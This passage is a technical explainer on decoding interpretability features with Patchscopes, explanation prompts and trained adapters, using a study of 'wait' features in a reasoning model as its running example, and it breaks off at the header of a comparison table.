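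Running the vector through the remaining layers can also miss an effect that the feature has in real text. Suppose the later layer instead adds ReLU(second number + third number − 1), where the third number is 1 in reasoning transcripts. In a transcript, the feature would raise the score of "Wait" by 1. Inserted alone, the vector (0, 1, 0) has no effect because ReLU(0) is 0.

The repetition prompt may not show whether a vector represents the current word or the next one. A vector that means "the current word is 'wait'" should lead the model to repeat "wait". A vector that means "the next word should be 'wait'" should also produce "wait", because the later layers only have to pass the prediction on. This matters for the top 50 features in the "wait" study, many of which fire on the word itself. A prompt without repetition could separate the two meanings. A vector for the next word should still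 produce "wait", whereas one for the current word should produce whatever tends to follow "wait".

### The original evidence

The evidence for the token identity prompt comes from hidden states. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took 2,000 texts, cut each at a random point and tried to predict the model's next token from the vector at each layer. They used four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, all released between 2021 and 2023. They mainly measured how often the decoded top token matched the model's actual top token.

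Unlike the Patchscope, the tuned lens needs training. It first applies a transformation, fitted on 10,000 other texts, that makes a vector from a given layer resemble one from the last layer. From layer 10 upward, the Patchscope did better than both the tuned lens and the logit lens in all four models, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. All three methods did poorly in the first ten layers, where the Patchscope was about level with the logit lens and the tuned lens was slightly better. The model is still combining each word with its context in these early layers, so its prediction may not have formed yet.

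Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried five random sets of repeated tokens with Llama 2 and found that the choice made little difference, especially in the upper layers. A prompt with only padding and a single token worked worse overall, so the repeated examples help.

Layer 15 is within the range where the Patchscope beat both lenses, which favours the Patchscope over the logit lens for the "wait" features. But those experiments decoded complete hidden states, and the results could be checked against the model's actual output. A feature vector is only one of many components of a hidden state and has no correct answer to check against, so the experiments can't show how often the Patchscope decodes a feature correctly.

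### The check in the "wait" study

Troitskii and colleagues adapted the repetition prompt to the format of a reasoning model. The user's turn asks the model to continue a pattern and lists three pairs: "cat cat", "1135 1135" and "hello hello". The model's turn begins with an opening think tag and a thought the researchers wrote in advance. The thought starts with "Okay I need to complete:", repeats the three pairs and ends with a question mark on its own line. Without this thought, the model would probably begin by discussing the request.

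They inserted each of the 100 selected features at its "corresponding layer", recorded the next-token probabilities, and averaged them separately for the top 50 and bottom 50 features. This analysis is in an appendix of the preprint but in the main results of the published version, as a "first check". The top features promoted "Wait" and related tokens. The bottom features showed no clear pattern, and the token with the highest average probability appears in the text only as a blank between quotation marks.

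Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to guess several settings:

| Setting | What the paper gives |
|---|---|
| Target prompt | Full text |
| Target layer | The "corresponding layer", presumably 15 |
| Target position | Not stated, presumably the final "?" |
| Target model | Not stated directly, presumably the reasoning model |
| Which of the feature's two vectors | Not stated, presumably the reasoning model's |
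| Injection scale | Not stated |
| Replacement or addition | Not stated |
| Run without a feature | None reported |

The published version is no more specific than the preprint. Both list code for training the crosscoders, finding top-activating examples, latent attribution and steering, but not for the Patchscope.

Two weak clues conflict on whether the vector replaced the stream or was added to it. Troitskii and colleagues call the method "patchscope-lens", and Ecosyste.ms' *nnterp* page documents a function with nearly the same name in that open-source library. In the library's paper, *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), a Patchscope replaces activations and steering adds a vector. This suggests replacement, if the researchers used the library. However, the tokens in their charts include a question mark. Addition would explain this more easily, because replacement leaves nothing of the prompt's question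 mark to influence the first output token. Alternatively, some features may simply promote question marks.

The result for the top features is unsurprising because latent attribution had already selected them for raising the probability of "wait" in reasoning text. The Patchscope adds evidence that at least some of these vectors also raise it outside reasoning text, in a prompt that gives the model no reason to reconsider.

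### What a group average can hide

The averages don't show how many of the top features produce "Wait". Suppose 5 of the 50 features give it a probability of 0.6 and the other 45 give it 0.002. The average is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.6 + 45 \times 0.002}{50} = 0.062$$

The average would be the same if all 50 features gave "Wait" a probability of 0.062. In the first case, by this test, 90% of the features have almost nothing to do with the word. The medians would differ, at 0.002 in the first case and 0.062 in the second.

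A token's average probability over a set of features limits how many of them can predict it strongly. If the average over 50 features is $\bar{p}$, at most $100\bar{p}$ of them can give the token a probability of 0.5 or more. The top marks on the vertical axes of the two charts in the "wait" study are 0.06 and 0.15. Averages that high for "Wait" would allow at most 6 and 15 such features, respectively. Most of the top features therefore probably don't decode to "Wait" with high confidence, although many could still raise its probability by a smaller amount.

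Averaging can also hide clear readings. Suppose each of the bottom 50 features gives a different word a probability of 0.9 and gives a line break 0.05. Each word then averages only about 0.018, so the line break comes first in the chart even though it isn't the top token for any feature. The group would seem to have no clear pattern, although every feature has a clear reading of its own. The steering experiments and top-activating examples suggest that the bottom features are varied, so this could partly explain the chart.

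Reporting each feature separately would be more informative, starting with the combined probability of all the wait tokens. When probability is split between "Wait", " Wait", "wait" and " wait", each can look unimportant in a list of top tokens. Dumas's library can track the combined probability of a chosen set of tokens, including versions with and without a leading space. A chart of the 50 totals would show whether the group's average comes from a few features or from most of them.

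### Suppressing features and baseline runs

A list of the most likely tokens after the insertion doesn't show which tokens the vector made less likely. If all of the bottom 50 features suppressed "Wait" perfectly in the Patchscope, the word would only be missing from their lists, as it would be for a feature unrelated to it. In the toy table, adding the suppressing vector leaves "?" and "The" in the same order with nearly the same probabilities. The effect is visible only by comparing the probability of "Wait" without the vector (0.042) and with it (0.006).

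A useful measure is the change in log probability for each token $y$:

$$\Delta(y) = \log p_{\text{with}}(y) - \log p_{\text{without}}(y)$$

$\Delta$ is positive for tokens that inserting the vector made more likely and negative for tokens it made less likely. For "Wait" in the toy case, adding the first vector multiplies the probability by about 6, and adding the second divides it by about 7. Sorting the vocabulary by $\Delta$ puts promoted tokens at one end and suppressed tokens at the other. Tokens with a tiny probability in both runs can have large values of $\Delta$ without mattering, so it is sensible to ignore them.

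The baseline also shows which tokens come from the prompt. The charts in the "wait" study include "Okay", "I" and "?", which all appear in the prompt. Without a baseline run, one can't tell whether the features promote these tokens or the model would have produced them anyway. The same is true of the blank token at the top of the bottom group's chart.

The untouched prompt is the right baseline when the vector is added to the stream, but it can mislead when the vector replaces the stream. In the toy table, replacing the stream with the suppressing vector raises the probability of "Wait" from 0.042 to 0.063, which makes the feature appear to promote "Wait". The increase comes from removing the strong prediction of "?". Replacing the stream with a vector of zeros gives each token a probability of one third, and compared with that baseline, the feature lowers "Wait" from 0.333 to 0.063.

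A vector of zeros is an unusual input for a model, so other replacement vectors may give a better baseline. Alternatives include random vectors of the same length, the vectors of features unrelated to "wait", and the average residual stream at that layer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses the average. The researchers also ran the Patchscope on the average activations of the original and fine-tuned models and compared the share of relevant words among the top 20 tokens.

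Suppression of a word is easier to detect when the word is already likely. Nothing in the "wait" study's prompt makes "wait" likely, so its baseline probability may be close to zero and can hardly fall further. One could replace the prompt's final question mark with "wait", so that the model would normally repeat the word, and add the feature vector at that position. A suppressing feature should then cause a large drop in the probability of "wait". Unrelated vectors of the same length could also disrupt the repetition, so evidence of suppression would require a larger drop than those vectors typically cause.

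Another option is to insert $-\mathbf{v}_k$ and see which tokens become more likely. Under the logit lens, this reverses the original ranking, so reading the original list from the bottom gives the same result. If the vector passes through more layers first, $\mathbf{v}_k$ and $-\mathbf{v}_k$ may not have opposite effects. Feature activations are never negative, so this feature never adds $-\mathbf{v}_k$ on real text, and the output may reflect an unnatural input.

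### Choosing the layer, the prompt and the decoding model

The natural target layer for a feature is the one where the crosscoder found it, because the layers above normally receive the vector from there. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used the same layer as source and target with the token identity prompt. Inserting the vector higher up leaves fewer layers to turn it into a word, so the result approaches that of the logit lens. Inserting it lower down sends it through layers that may use the same direction for something else.

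Trying every layer and keeping the best result makes success easier. In a separate experiment on facts such as a country's currency, Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it appeared in the first 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer. This can show that the information is recoverable, but someone who searched all the layers for "Wait" would have to run the same search with the baseline vectors.

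The format of the prompt can determine the top token. In a pattern such as "cat->cat", an arrow should follow a lone word, and the repeated word comes only after that. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gives an example from a model trained to love cats. The top token was "->" with a probability of 0.953, while "cat" was fifth with about 0.003. The reading was still useful because "tiger" and "kitty" were also in the top ten, but someone who looked only at the top token would have missed the connection to cats. Troitskii and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the pairs without arrows.

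Words in the prompt can also appear in the output for reasons unrelated to the feature, so a prompt that contains "cat" is a poor test of a feature about cats. For the "wait" features, "Okay" in the prewritten thought would be worth replacing, since a reasoning model often uses both words at the start of a sentence. Pooling results from several prompts, as the researchers did for the activation differences, reduces the influence of any one prompt. Prompts that ask for a description in a phrase or sentence can reveal meanings that don't fit in a single token.

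Either model can decode either of the feature's two vectors. To explain why the reasoning model writes "wait", one should insert the reasoning vector into the reasoning model, because that vector and that model's layers produce the word. Inserting the base vector into the base model shows what the feature did before reasoning training. If only the first of these combinations gives "Wait", either the vector or the later layers must have changed. Inserting the reasoning vector into the base model helps show which changed. If "Wait" still appears, the base model's later layers could already turn this vector into the word, and the change was probably in the vector.

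A failure in the base model would be harder to interpret, because that model was not trained on the reasoning model's format and may not follow a prompt with a think tag and a prewritten thought. One should first check that it can repeat an ordinary word in that prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues transferred hidden states from smaller to larger versions of Vicuna and Pythia, but they first learned a transformation between the two models' layers for next-token prediction. The base and reasoning models here have vectors of the same size, so a vector can be inserted without a transformation, though a direction may have changed meaning during training.

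The base-only features in the bottom 50 are also harder to decode in the reasoning model, where their vectors are close to zero. Such a vector may have almost no effect when inserted at its original length, and scaling it up to a standard length amplifies a direction that the crosscoder's training did little to make accurate. Both problems could contribute to the lack of a pattern in the bottom group, and decoding these features separately in the base model would help.

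The Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, notes on a page about the method that the source model, the target model or the prompt could each cause an unreadable result, and suggests trying several target models. With a feature vector, the cause could also be the scale, the missing components or the feature itself, which may not correspond to any word. A practical test is to run the same setup on a vector with a known meaning, such as the hidden state of an ordinary word at layer 15. If the model can't name that word, its failure to name a feature is little evidence about the feature.

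## Asking the model to describe a feature in words

A single token can't describe a behaviour such as restarting from an earlier step. Some features that lower the probability of "wait" fire where the model restarts its thinking, and the most likely next token for such a feature might be "So" or a line break, neither of which explains much. An explanation prompt lets the model answer in a phrase or a sentence. The researcher uses the prompt to ask what a placeholder word means, and replaces the placeholder's vector with the feature vector before the model answers.

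### The explanation prompt

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used a chat model's ability to summarise a message it has just received. In their prompt, the user's message is a placeholder repeated five times, and the model's reply begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They took a hidden state from another text, substituted it for all five placeholders at layer 3, and let the model finish the reply.

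To check the readings, they used synthetic text games in which they knew the state of every object. They inserted the vector from an object's last mention and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model choose between the object's true state and a false one. The model chose correctly 60 to 80% of the time, depending on the layer the vector came from, while guessing would be right about half the time. The 7-billion-parameter version chose neither option in 27% of cases, compared with 4% for the larger model, but was about as accurate when it did choose. The model in the "wait" study has 8 billion parameters, so if it can't describe a feature, it may not have followed the prompt.

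A model also tends to keep writing once it has started. If a description reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have contained only Mount Everest, and the rest may come from what the model knows about the mountain. Chen and colleagues separate the two with a relevancy score for each token $t_i$ of the description:

$$r_i = P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i}, \text{vector}) - P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i})$$

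A word's score is its probability with the vector inserted minus its probability with the placeholder left alone, in both cases given the description so far. Suppose a feature leads the model to write "pausing to check an earlier step". If "pausing" has a probability of 0.30 with the vector and 0.001 without it, its score is 0.299, which makes it good evidence about the feature. If "step" has probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, its score is only 0.02, so it isn't good evidence, because the preceding words already make it likely.

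Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, used the same idea on feature vectors. Their prompt asks 'What is the meaning of the word "X"?', and the reply begins with 'The meaning of the word "X" is' and an opening quotation mark, so the model supplies a definition. They replaced the residual stream at each "X" with the feature vector multiplied by a scale. The method needs no corpus and no second, larger model, but they weren't confident that it should replace automated labels. They recommended reading both because the two methods make different errors.

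Most of their features came from layers 6 and 12 of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, but they inserted the vectors at layer 2. With a repetition prompt, there is a good case for inserting a feature at its own layer. In an explanation prompt, however, the placeholder sits in the middle of the text, so attention has to carry the information from there to the end of the prompt before the model can use it. Chen and colleagues got better accuracy when they inserted below layer 20, and suggest that inserting later leaves too few layers for attention to do this.

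A reasoning model would normally start with a chain of thought about this question. To prevent that, the prompt could end with an empty pair of think tags and the beginning of the answer. The "wait" study used only a repetition prompt for its Patchscope, so there are no descriptions of its 100 features to compare with the token probabilities.

### Features tied to a spelling

The explanation prompt works poorly when a feature represents a particular string of letters. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe a Gemma feature that fires most strongly on the word "compile" and weakly on some synonyms. The model described the word's broader meaning but didn't produce the word itself. Another feature fires only on words that start with "Char", which a reader couldn't work out from the model's descriptions. These included "a give or gift", apparently from "charity", and something beautiful, pleasant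 or charming.

For such features they tried a different prompt, which asks the model to repeat "X" four times exactly as written. The reply already contains three numbered copies of "X", and the model has to supply the fourth. This prompt partly recovered the "Char" feature. Failures are also easier to notice with it, because the model usually produces a blank or the word "repeat", which it probably copied from the prompt.

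The two prompts could complement each other for a feature that promotes "wait". A repeat prompt might produce "wait" whether the feature represents the everyday word or doubt about the last step. The explanation prompt could help tell which. An output like "to stay somewhere until something happens" would suggest the everyday word, while "a sign that the previous statement is wrong" would suggest doubt.

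A reader who commented on *Self-explaining SAE features* got more reliable results by adding five to ten of the feature's top-activating examples to the prompt. The reader replaced the activating word in each example with a placeholder that held the feature vector. The model then named "compile" at every scale the reader tried from 10 to 100. But one example was about using web beacons to compile information, and a model could fill in that blank without the vector, so this prompt needs a control run with empty placeholders. The prompt also failed on a feature for pairs of names, which the reader's shorter prompt had handled.

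### Traces of the placeholder

Replacing the placeholder's vector at layer 15 doesn't remove the placeholder from the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had two Vicuna models describe well-known and obscure subjects from Wikipedia, inserting each vector at the layer it came from. The descriptions improved over the first five layers and then slowly got worse. The researchers suspected that this was because later insertions leave the original placeholder, "x", in more of the lower layers.

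They point out that this affects only outputs of more than one token. In their prompt, the placeholder comes last, so the model computes the first output token directly from the inserted vector. In the explanation prompt, several words follow the placeholder and attend to it in the lower layers, so even the first word of the description can reflect the placeholder.

The reader who commented on *Self-explaining SAE features* saw what looks like the same effect. At high scales, the descriptions drifted toward letters and characters, as if the model were defining the letter "X". The reader found the results clearer after replacing "X" with the tokenizer's marker for unknown text and cutting most of the other words from the prompt. The insertion was at layer 2, so even two layers may be enough for the placeholder to affect the description.

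Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, avoid the problem by inserting the vector before the first layer, in place of the placeholder's embedding, so no layer receives the original word. But the vector then passes through early layers that don't normally receive it. For a layer-15 "wait" feature, one could insert the vector at layer 0 in one run and at layer 15 in another, and trust a description more if it appears in both.

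### Choosing the injection scale

Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 32 scales between 0 and 200 for each feature. At low scales, they often got contradictory descriptions, probably because the signal was too weak for the model to detect. At high scales, they got descriptions that would fit almost anything, such as one that defined the feature only as some word or phrase with a specific meaning. Both kinds are fluent, so a reader can't tell from a single description that the scale was wrong. Pepper and colleagues report a case in which untrained insertion at three scales led the model to describe a feature for event-handling code as a small hill, an alarm and a formal meeting.

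Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, had a similar problem with the vectors that a layer's MLP adds to the stream. When they inserted one such vector from the word "Wales" unchanged, the model produced "Tesla, Car Company". After they amplified it, the model produced "Royalty Title of a Woman", which makes sense because the stream decoded to "British Princess" once the layer had added this vector. They also warn that too much amplification can distort a vector. Someone who expects a certain meaning could keep changing the scale until that meaning appears, so the scale should be chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on the expected answer.

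Kharlapenko and colleagues tested two measurements for this purpose. The first, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between the feature vector and the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, measured at layer 16. It shows how much of the feature has reached the position where the answer begins. The second is the entropy of the probabilities for the first token of the answer, which is low when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens.

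Neither measurement works well alone. Self-similarity keeps rising after the descriptions have become generic, so it favours scales that are too high. Entropy often has a local minimum near the best scale, typically between 30 and 50, but its lowest value is usually at a smaller scale and sometimes at zero. With nothing inserted, the model can be confident about an answer that has nothing to do with the feature. The researchers therefore divided each measurement by its largest value, to put both on the same range. They then combined self-similarity $S$ and entropy $H$ at each injection scale $s$ with a weight $w$:

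$$C(s) = w\,S(s) - (1-w)\,H(s)$$

The made-up values below show how the combination can succeed where both parts fail. The weight is 0.5.

| Scale | Self-similarity $S$ | Entropy $H$ | Combined score $C$ | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.20 | unrelated to the feature |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.20 | different on every attempt |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 | "to stop and reconsider" |
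| 80 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | "an action or process" |
| 160 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | "a word or phrase" |

Self-similarity alone would select 160 and entropy alone would select 0, but the combined score selects 40.

On real features, the three scales with the highest combined scores included the best scale much more often than the top three by one measurement alone. The effect on agreement with existing labels was small. Kharlapenko and colleagues had Llama 70B compare their descriptions with automated labels for half of the features in a layer-6 SAE, after removing the features with low self-similarity. Llama judged that the descriptions agreed with the labels for about 51% of features when all 32 descriptions were used and about 54% when only the top three were used. Choosing three scales automatically did not reduce agreement, and it leaves a person far fewer descriptions to read.

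They also used the peak of self-similarity to detect features that the method can't describe, and suggested that a value above about 0.01 generally means success. This threshold is hard to interpret because two random directions in Gemma 2B's stream of 2,048 numbers would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. A fairer test would be to measure the peak for random vectors inserted in the same way. The threshold also needs adjusting for each layer and can be wrong in both directions. One feature had low self-similarity even though both prompts captured part of its meaning, while a feature for "Sara" and "trace" had high self-similarity even though both prompts failed.

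The relative strength of a scale of 40 also depends on the model, since the stream's typical length varies. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead set the inserted vector's length as a fraction of the stream's average length at the positions where they add it. After they fine-tuned the model on labelled features, its descriptions agreed with reference labels for 51 to 54% of the features in one test set at any fraction from 0.1 to 1, but for only 19% at 0.01. Training evidently makes the exact scale matter much less, as long as the vector isn't too weak.

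### Training an adapter

Fine-tuning changes the model that writes the descriptions, so it is no longer exactly the model under study. Pepper and colleagues leave the model as it is and train only a small transformation of the vector, called an adapter:

$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \alpha\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the feature vector, $\alpha$ is a single learned scale, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned bias vector shared by all features. For a stream of $d$ numbers, the adapter has $d+1$ parameters, or 4,097 for Llama-3.1-8B. One training set contained 45,418 feature vectors from a Goodfire SAE on layer 19, each with an automated label. For each vector and its label, the researchers inserted $f(\mathbf{h})$ into an explanation prompt, measured the probability the model gave the label's tokens, and adjusted $\alpha$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to increase it. Training took four to six hours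 on one GPU for models of this size.

They then tested descriptions of features that the adapter had not seen. For generation scoring, the model wrote short conversations from each description, and a conversation counted as a hit if the feature fired anywhere in it. For detection scoring, they reported F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that activate the feature with the share of activating texts that the scorer flags. The 8B results cover two SAEs, and the adapter in each column was trained on labels from that column's SAE.

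| Source of the description | 8B hit rate, Goodfire | 8B hit rate, Llama Scope | 8B detection F1, Llama Scope | 70B hit rate, Goodfire | 70B detection F1, Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter: scale and bias | 59.2% | 46.1% | 0.706 | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| Adapter with extra low-rank term | 55.2% | 44.6% | 0.722 | 69.7% | 0.747 |
| Untrained insertion | 36.4% | 30.1% | 0.577 | 48.1% | 0.538 |
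| Automated label | 50.8% | 36.6% | 0.722 | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| Automated label and five paraphrases | 56.1% | 41.1% | 0.712 | 60.4% | 0.701 |

The low-rank term lets the adapter treat some directions differently from others, at the cost of more parameters.

Both adapters clearly beat untrained insertion, but the comparison with automated labels is closer. The last row, which uses paraphrases of those labels, is the fairest baseline. Every method supplied six candidates per feature, and the researchers kept the one that scored best in a first round, then scored it again. The adapters' candidates came from six scales, but the plain automated label was the same text six times, so it gained nothing from this selection. The simple adapter's hit rate on Goodfire features was about 3 points higher than the paraphrases' at 8B and 6 points higher at 70B. In detection, the best adapter matched the automated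 labels at 8B and beat them at 70B.

Choosing among the candidate descriptions requires the SAE's encoder to measure whether the feature fires. These scores therefore apply to a procedure that generates descriptions from the vector and filters them by activation. A hit is also a lenient standard, because a feature that fires on nearly every full stop would get a high hit rate with almost any description. For a feature like 1565 in the "wait" study, one would also need the hit rate on unrelated conversations.

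The description of a feature that scores best on generation can be very different from the one that scores best on detection. In one extreme case at 70B, the description with a perfect detection score was about rhetorical questions and disbelief, and the one with a perfect generation hit rate was about a pun on "chicken" and "egg". Each scored zero on the other test. Among the 20 features with the largest disagreements for each adapter, the best description for generation came from a higher scale than the best one for detection in 17 cases. Lower scales tended to give broad categories, which cover more of a feature's weak activations, and higher scales gave specific concepts that activate it reliably.

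### The bias and its default answers

The bias vector accounts for about 85% of the best adapter's improvement over inserting the feature's vector unchanged. Pepper and colleagues measured this with the validation loss, the average negative log probability of each token in labels that the adapter had not seen. Inserting the feature's vector unchanged gave a loss of 4.834. A learned scale reduced it to 4.543, and adding the bias reduced it to 1.787. The best adapter, with a low-rank term, reached 1.619. Adding the bias raised the typical probability of each correct token from about 1% to about 17%.

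Since the bias is the same for every feature, it can't contain anything about a particular one. It mainly makes the model write something that looks like a feature label. If the injection scale is $s$ and the feature's direction has length 1, the inserted vector is

$$\alpha s\,\hat{\mathbf{h}} + \mathbf{b}$$

As $s$ approaches zero, this becomes $\mathbf{b}$ for every feature, so the model gives the same default answer each time. Pepper and colleagues inserted a vector of zeros to see these defaults. The adapter trained on Goodfire labels produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". One trained on descriptions of Wikipedia topics produced a description of the Russian composer who wrote *Eugene Onegin*.

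Another experiment trained an adapter on labels written entirely in capitals, then varied the scale on 1,000 new features, and showed the feature overriding the default.

| Scale | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

At the lowest scale, the bias completely determines the format, and the descriptions are mostly wrong. By scale 1.3, the hit rate more than triples while nearly all the descriptions are still in capitals, so the feature vector must be supplying the content. The 85% is a share of the improvement in predicting label text, and much of that text is the same across labels. It doesn't mean that 85% of descriptions are defaults.

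An adapter's default answer can still be mistaken for a description of an individual feature. If an adapter described a feature that suppresses "wait" as "the assistant is providing alternatives", this could look like a finding about reasoning, but the adapter gives nearly the same description for a vector of zeros. It makes sense to collect descriptions of zeros and random directions first, and to give little weight to any feature description that resembles them.

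The adapter's descriptions also reflect how its training labels were made. For SAE features, a language model wrote the labels from activating examples, so the adapter learns to predict from the decoder vector what activates a feature. Untrained insertion isn't fitted to these labels and shows how the later layers can use the vector. A trained adapter's description is therefore weaker evidence than untrained insertion about what the feature does, even though the adapter never uses the encoder. Pepper and colleagues argue that an adapter can be more accurate than its labels, just as a fitted line can be more accurate than noisy data points. But training only averages out errors that vary from label to label. If the labels consistently describe what a text is about and miss what comes next, the adapter will learn to do the same.

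Meng and colleagues' fine-tuned model has the same limitation. Before fine-tuning, the model's descriptions agreed with the reference labels for 1.2 to 2.5% of features. Training on 1,500 examples raised this to 36–74%, depending on the test set. The untrained figure is far below the 51% that Kharlapenko and colleagues found, but they used a different model, a different judge, and many scales per feature. The reference labels come from activating examples, so agreement with them doesn't establish that a description is correct, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge.

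They also reversed the sign of some vectors. The description "lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "recent events" became "dates and years". These meanings are related, not opposite. So if a feature suppresses "wait", describing its reversed vector may not reveal that.

Training an adapter for the "wait" crosscoder would require many more labels than the 100 that Troitskii and colleagues generated. Pepper and colleagues saw diminishing returns only after 20,000 to 30,000 labelled vectors. Training on Wikipedia topics needs no feature labels, and on Llama-3.1-8B such an adapter raised the hit rate on Goodfire features from 36.4% to 47.0%. But on Gemma-2-9B, this kind of adapter did worse than untrained insertion (17.1% against 28.5%). Using labels from another layer is more promising. One adapter trained on features from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better than 32 adapters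 trained on one layer each.

### Whose knowledge the description reports

The model that writes a description may use its own knowledge to fill in what the vector lacks. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this on hidden states. They call the model that produced the hidden state the target and the model that describes it the verbalizer.

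They began with a benchmark from the original Patchscopes work, in which the verbalizer must recover facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the same model the source text and the question but no hidden state. They also tested LIT, a method that fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about all the hidden states in a layer. The table gives the accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

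| Fact to recover | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The text-only baseline beat Patchscopes on every kind of fact, though the difference for sports was too small to be reliable. Patchscopes did worse even though it got a separate attempt at each layer of the verbalizer and needed only one to be right. A good score on this benchmark therefore doesn't require any information about the target's internal workings. For example, the verbalizer could decode "Japan" from the hidden state and supply "yen" from its own knowledge.

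This explanation works only if the hidden state contains enough of the text. Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct the source text from layer-15 hidden states, then had a language model answer questions using the reconstruction. With a single hidden state, this method did about as well as Patchscopes on half of the tasks and worse on the others. It came close to LIT on most tasks when it used all of the layer's hidden states.

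They next fine-tuned the target on knowledge the verbalizer lacked, using biographies of made-up people with made-up countries, foods and sports. The target learned the facts, but Patchscopes and LIT both scored zero on all six attributes. In another version, the people had real attributes, but not the ones their names suggested. Given this target's hidden states, the verbalizer did better at giving the stereotypical attributes than the ones the target had learned.

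The problem may be less severe than the zeros suggest. To succeed, a verbalizer would have to produce an invented word it had never seen, and the facts may not have been easy to read from the hidden states. In a larger version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states reached only 18 to 38%.

In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had learned the invented facts and the target had not. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but Patchscopes scored 24 to 50% and LIT scored 12 to 45%. Some of this could be guessing, since there were at most ten answers per attribute and Patchscopes had many attempts. But even a guess from the list of invented answers uses words the target never learned, so the verbalizer was adding its own knowledge.

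These results bear on a claim by Pepper and colleagues that their method can reveal unspoken reasoning. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complete sentences such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", then checked descriptions of its hidden states for the link that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, in this case Plato. The trained adapter's descriptions included the link at least once for 455 of 500 prompts, compared with 282 for untrained insertion. But a verbalizer that recovered "The Republic" from the hidden state could produce "Plato" itself, so the experiment doesn't show that Llama had represented Plato while answering.

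A feature vector, unlike a hidden state, has no source text. A verbalizer therefore can't succeed by reconstructing the input, and the text-only baseline has no direct equivalent, unless the prompt supplies text by including activating examples. When the model under study also writes the description, it can't add facts it never learned.

The model can add facts that the feature doesn't contain. Suppose a vector represents only the word "wait". That word often introduces corrections in the text the model was trained on, so the model might describe the vector as "a signal to reconsider the previous step". This would be true of how the word is used in reasoning text, but it would wrongly suggest that the feature represents reconsidering. One check is to put the word "wait" itself in the explanation prompt, without inserting the vector. If the model gives the same description, the vector has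 added nothing beyond the word. If the model mentions reconsidering only when the vector is inserted, that is better evidence that the feature has a broader meaning.

Using two models brings back the mismatch that Li and colleagues studied. If one inserts the base model's feature vector into the reasoning model, a description of self-correction may reflect what the reasoning model learned later. One should therefore first use each vector's own model to describe it.

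Some evidence suggests that models can explain themselves better than other models can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025 preprint) reports that models trained to explain their own features do so more accurately than other models trained on the same task, and that accuracy rises with the similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the evidence as mixed. It cites a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, than at predicting other models'. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes a drawback of similarity, which is that a verbalizer built from the same base model shares the target's prior assumptions, making it hard to tell whether a statement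 came from the vector or from those assumptions.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct text from a hidden state, then have a separate frozen model answer questions using only that text, so readers can see what each answer was based on. Generation scoring offers a similar check for a feature vector, which has no original text to reconstruct. If the feature fires on passages written from the description and stays inactive on similar passages that don't fit, the description correctly predicts the feature's activations, whatever knowledge the model used to write the description.

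## Comparing the two readings and settling disagreements

Top-activating examples show what makes a feature fire, and a Patchscope shows what its vector leads the model to write. The two can differ without either being wrong. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a language-model agent that describes each side of a feature separately and tests both descriptions. Both descriptions passed for 215 features of Gemma-2-2B, but they had the same meaning for only 29% of these. Another 64% had descriptions with different but plausibly linked meanings, as with a feature that fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The researchers could not establish a link for the other 7%, which include a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

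Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found somewhat more agreement in the same model. For 100 features, they compared a description written from top-activating examples with one from the logit lens's top tokens. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23, the logit-lens description was a more general version of the other, and for another 23 the two covered different aspects that made sense together. The other 13 pairs had no clear relation. Both studies considered only descriptions that had passed a test on each side, so untested readings probably disagree more often.

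### The four outcomes

| Outcome | Likely causes | Next check | Example of a label the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|---|
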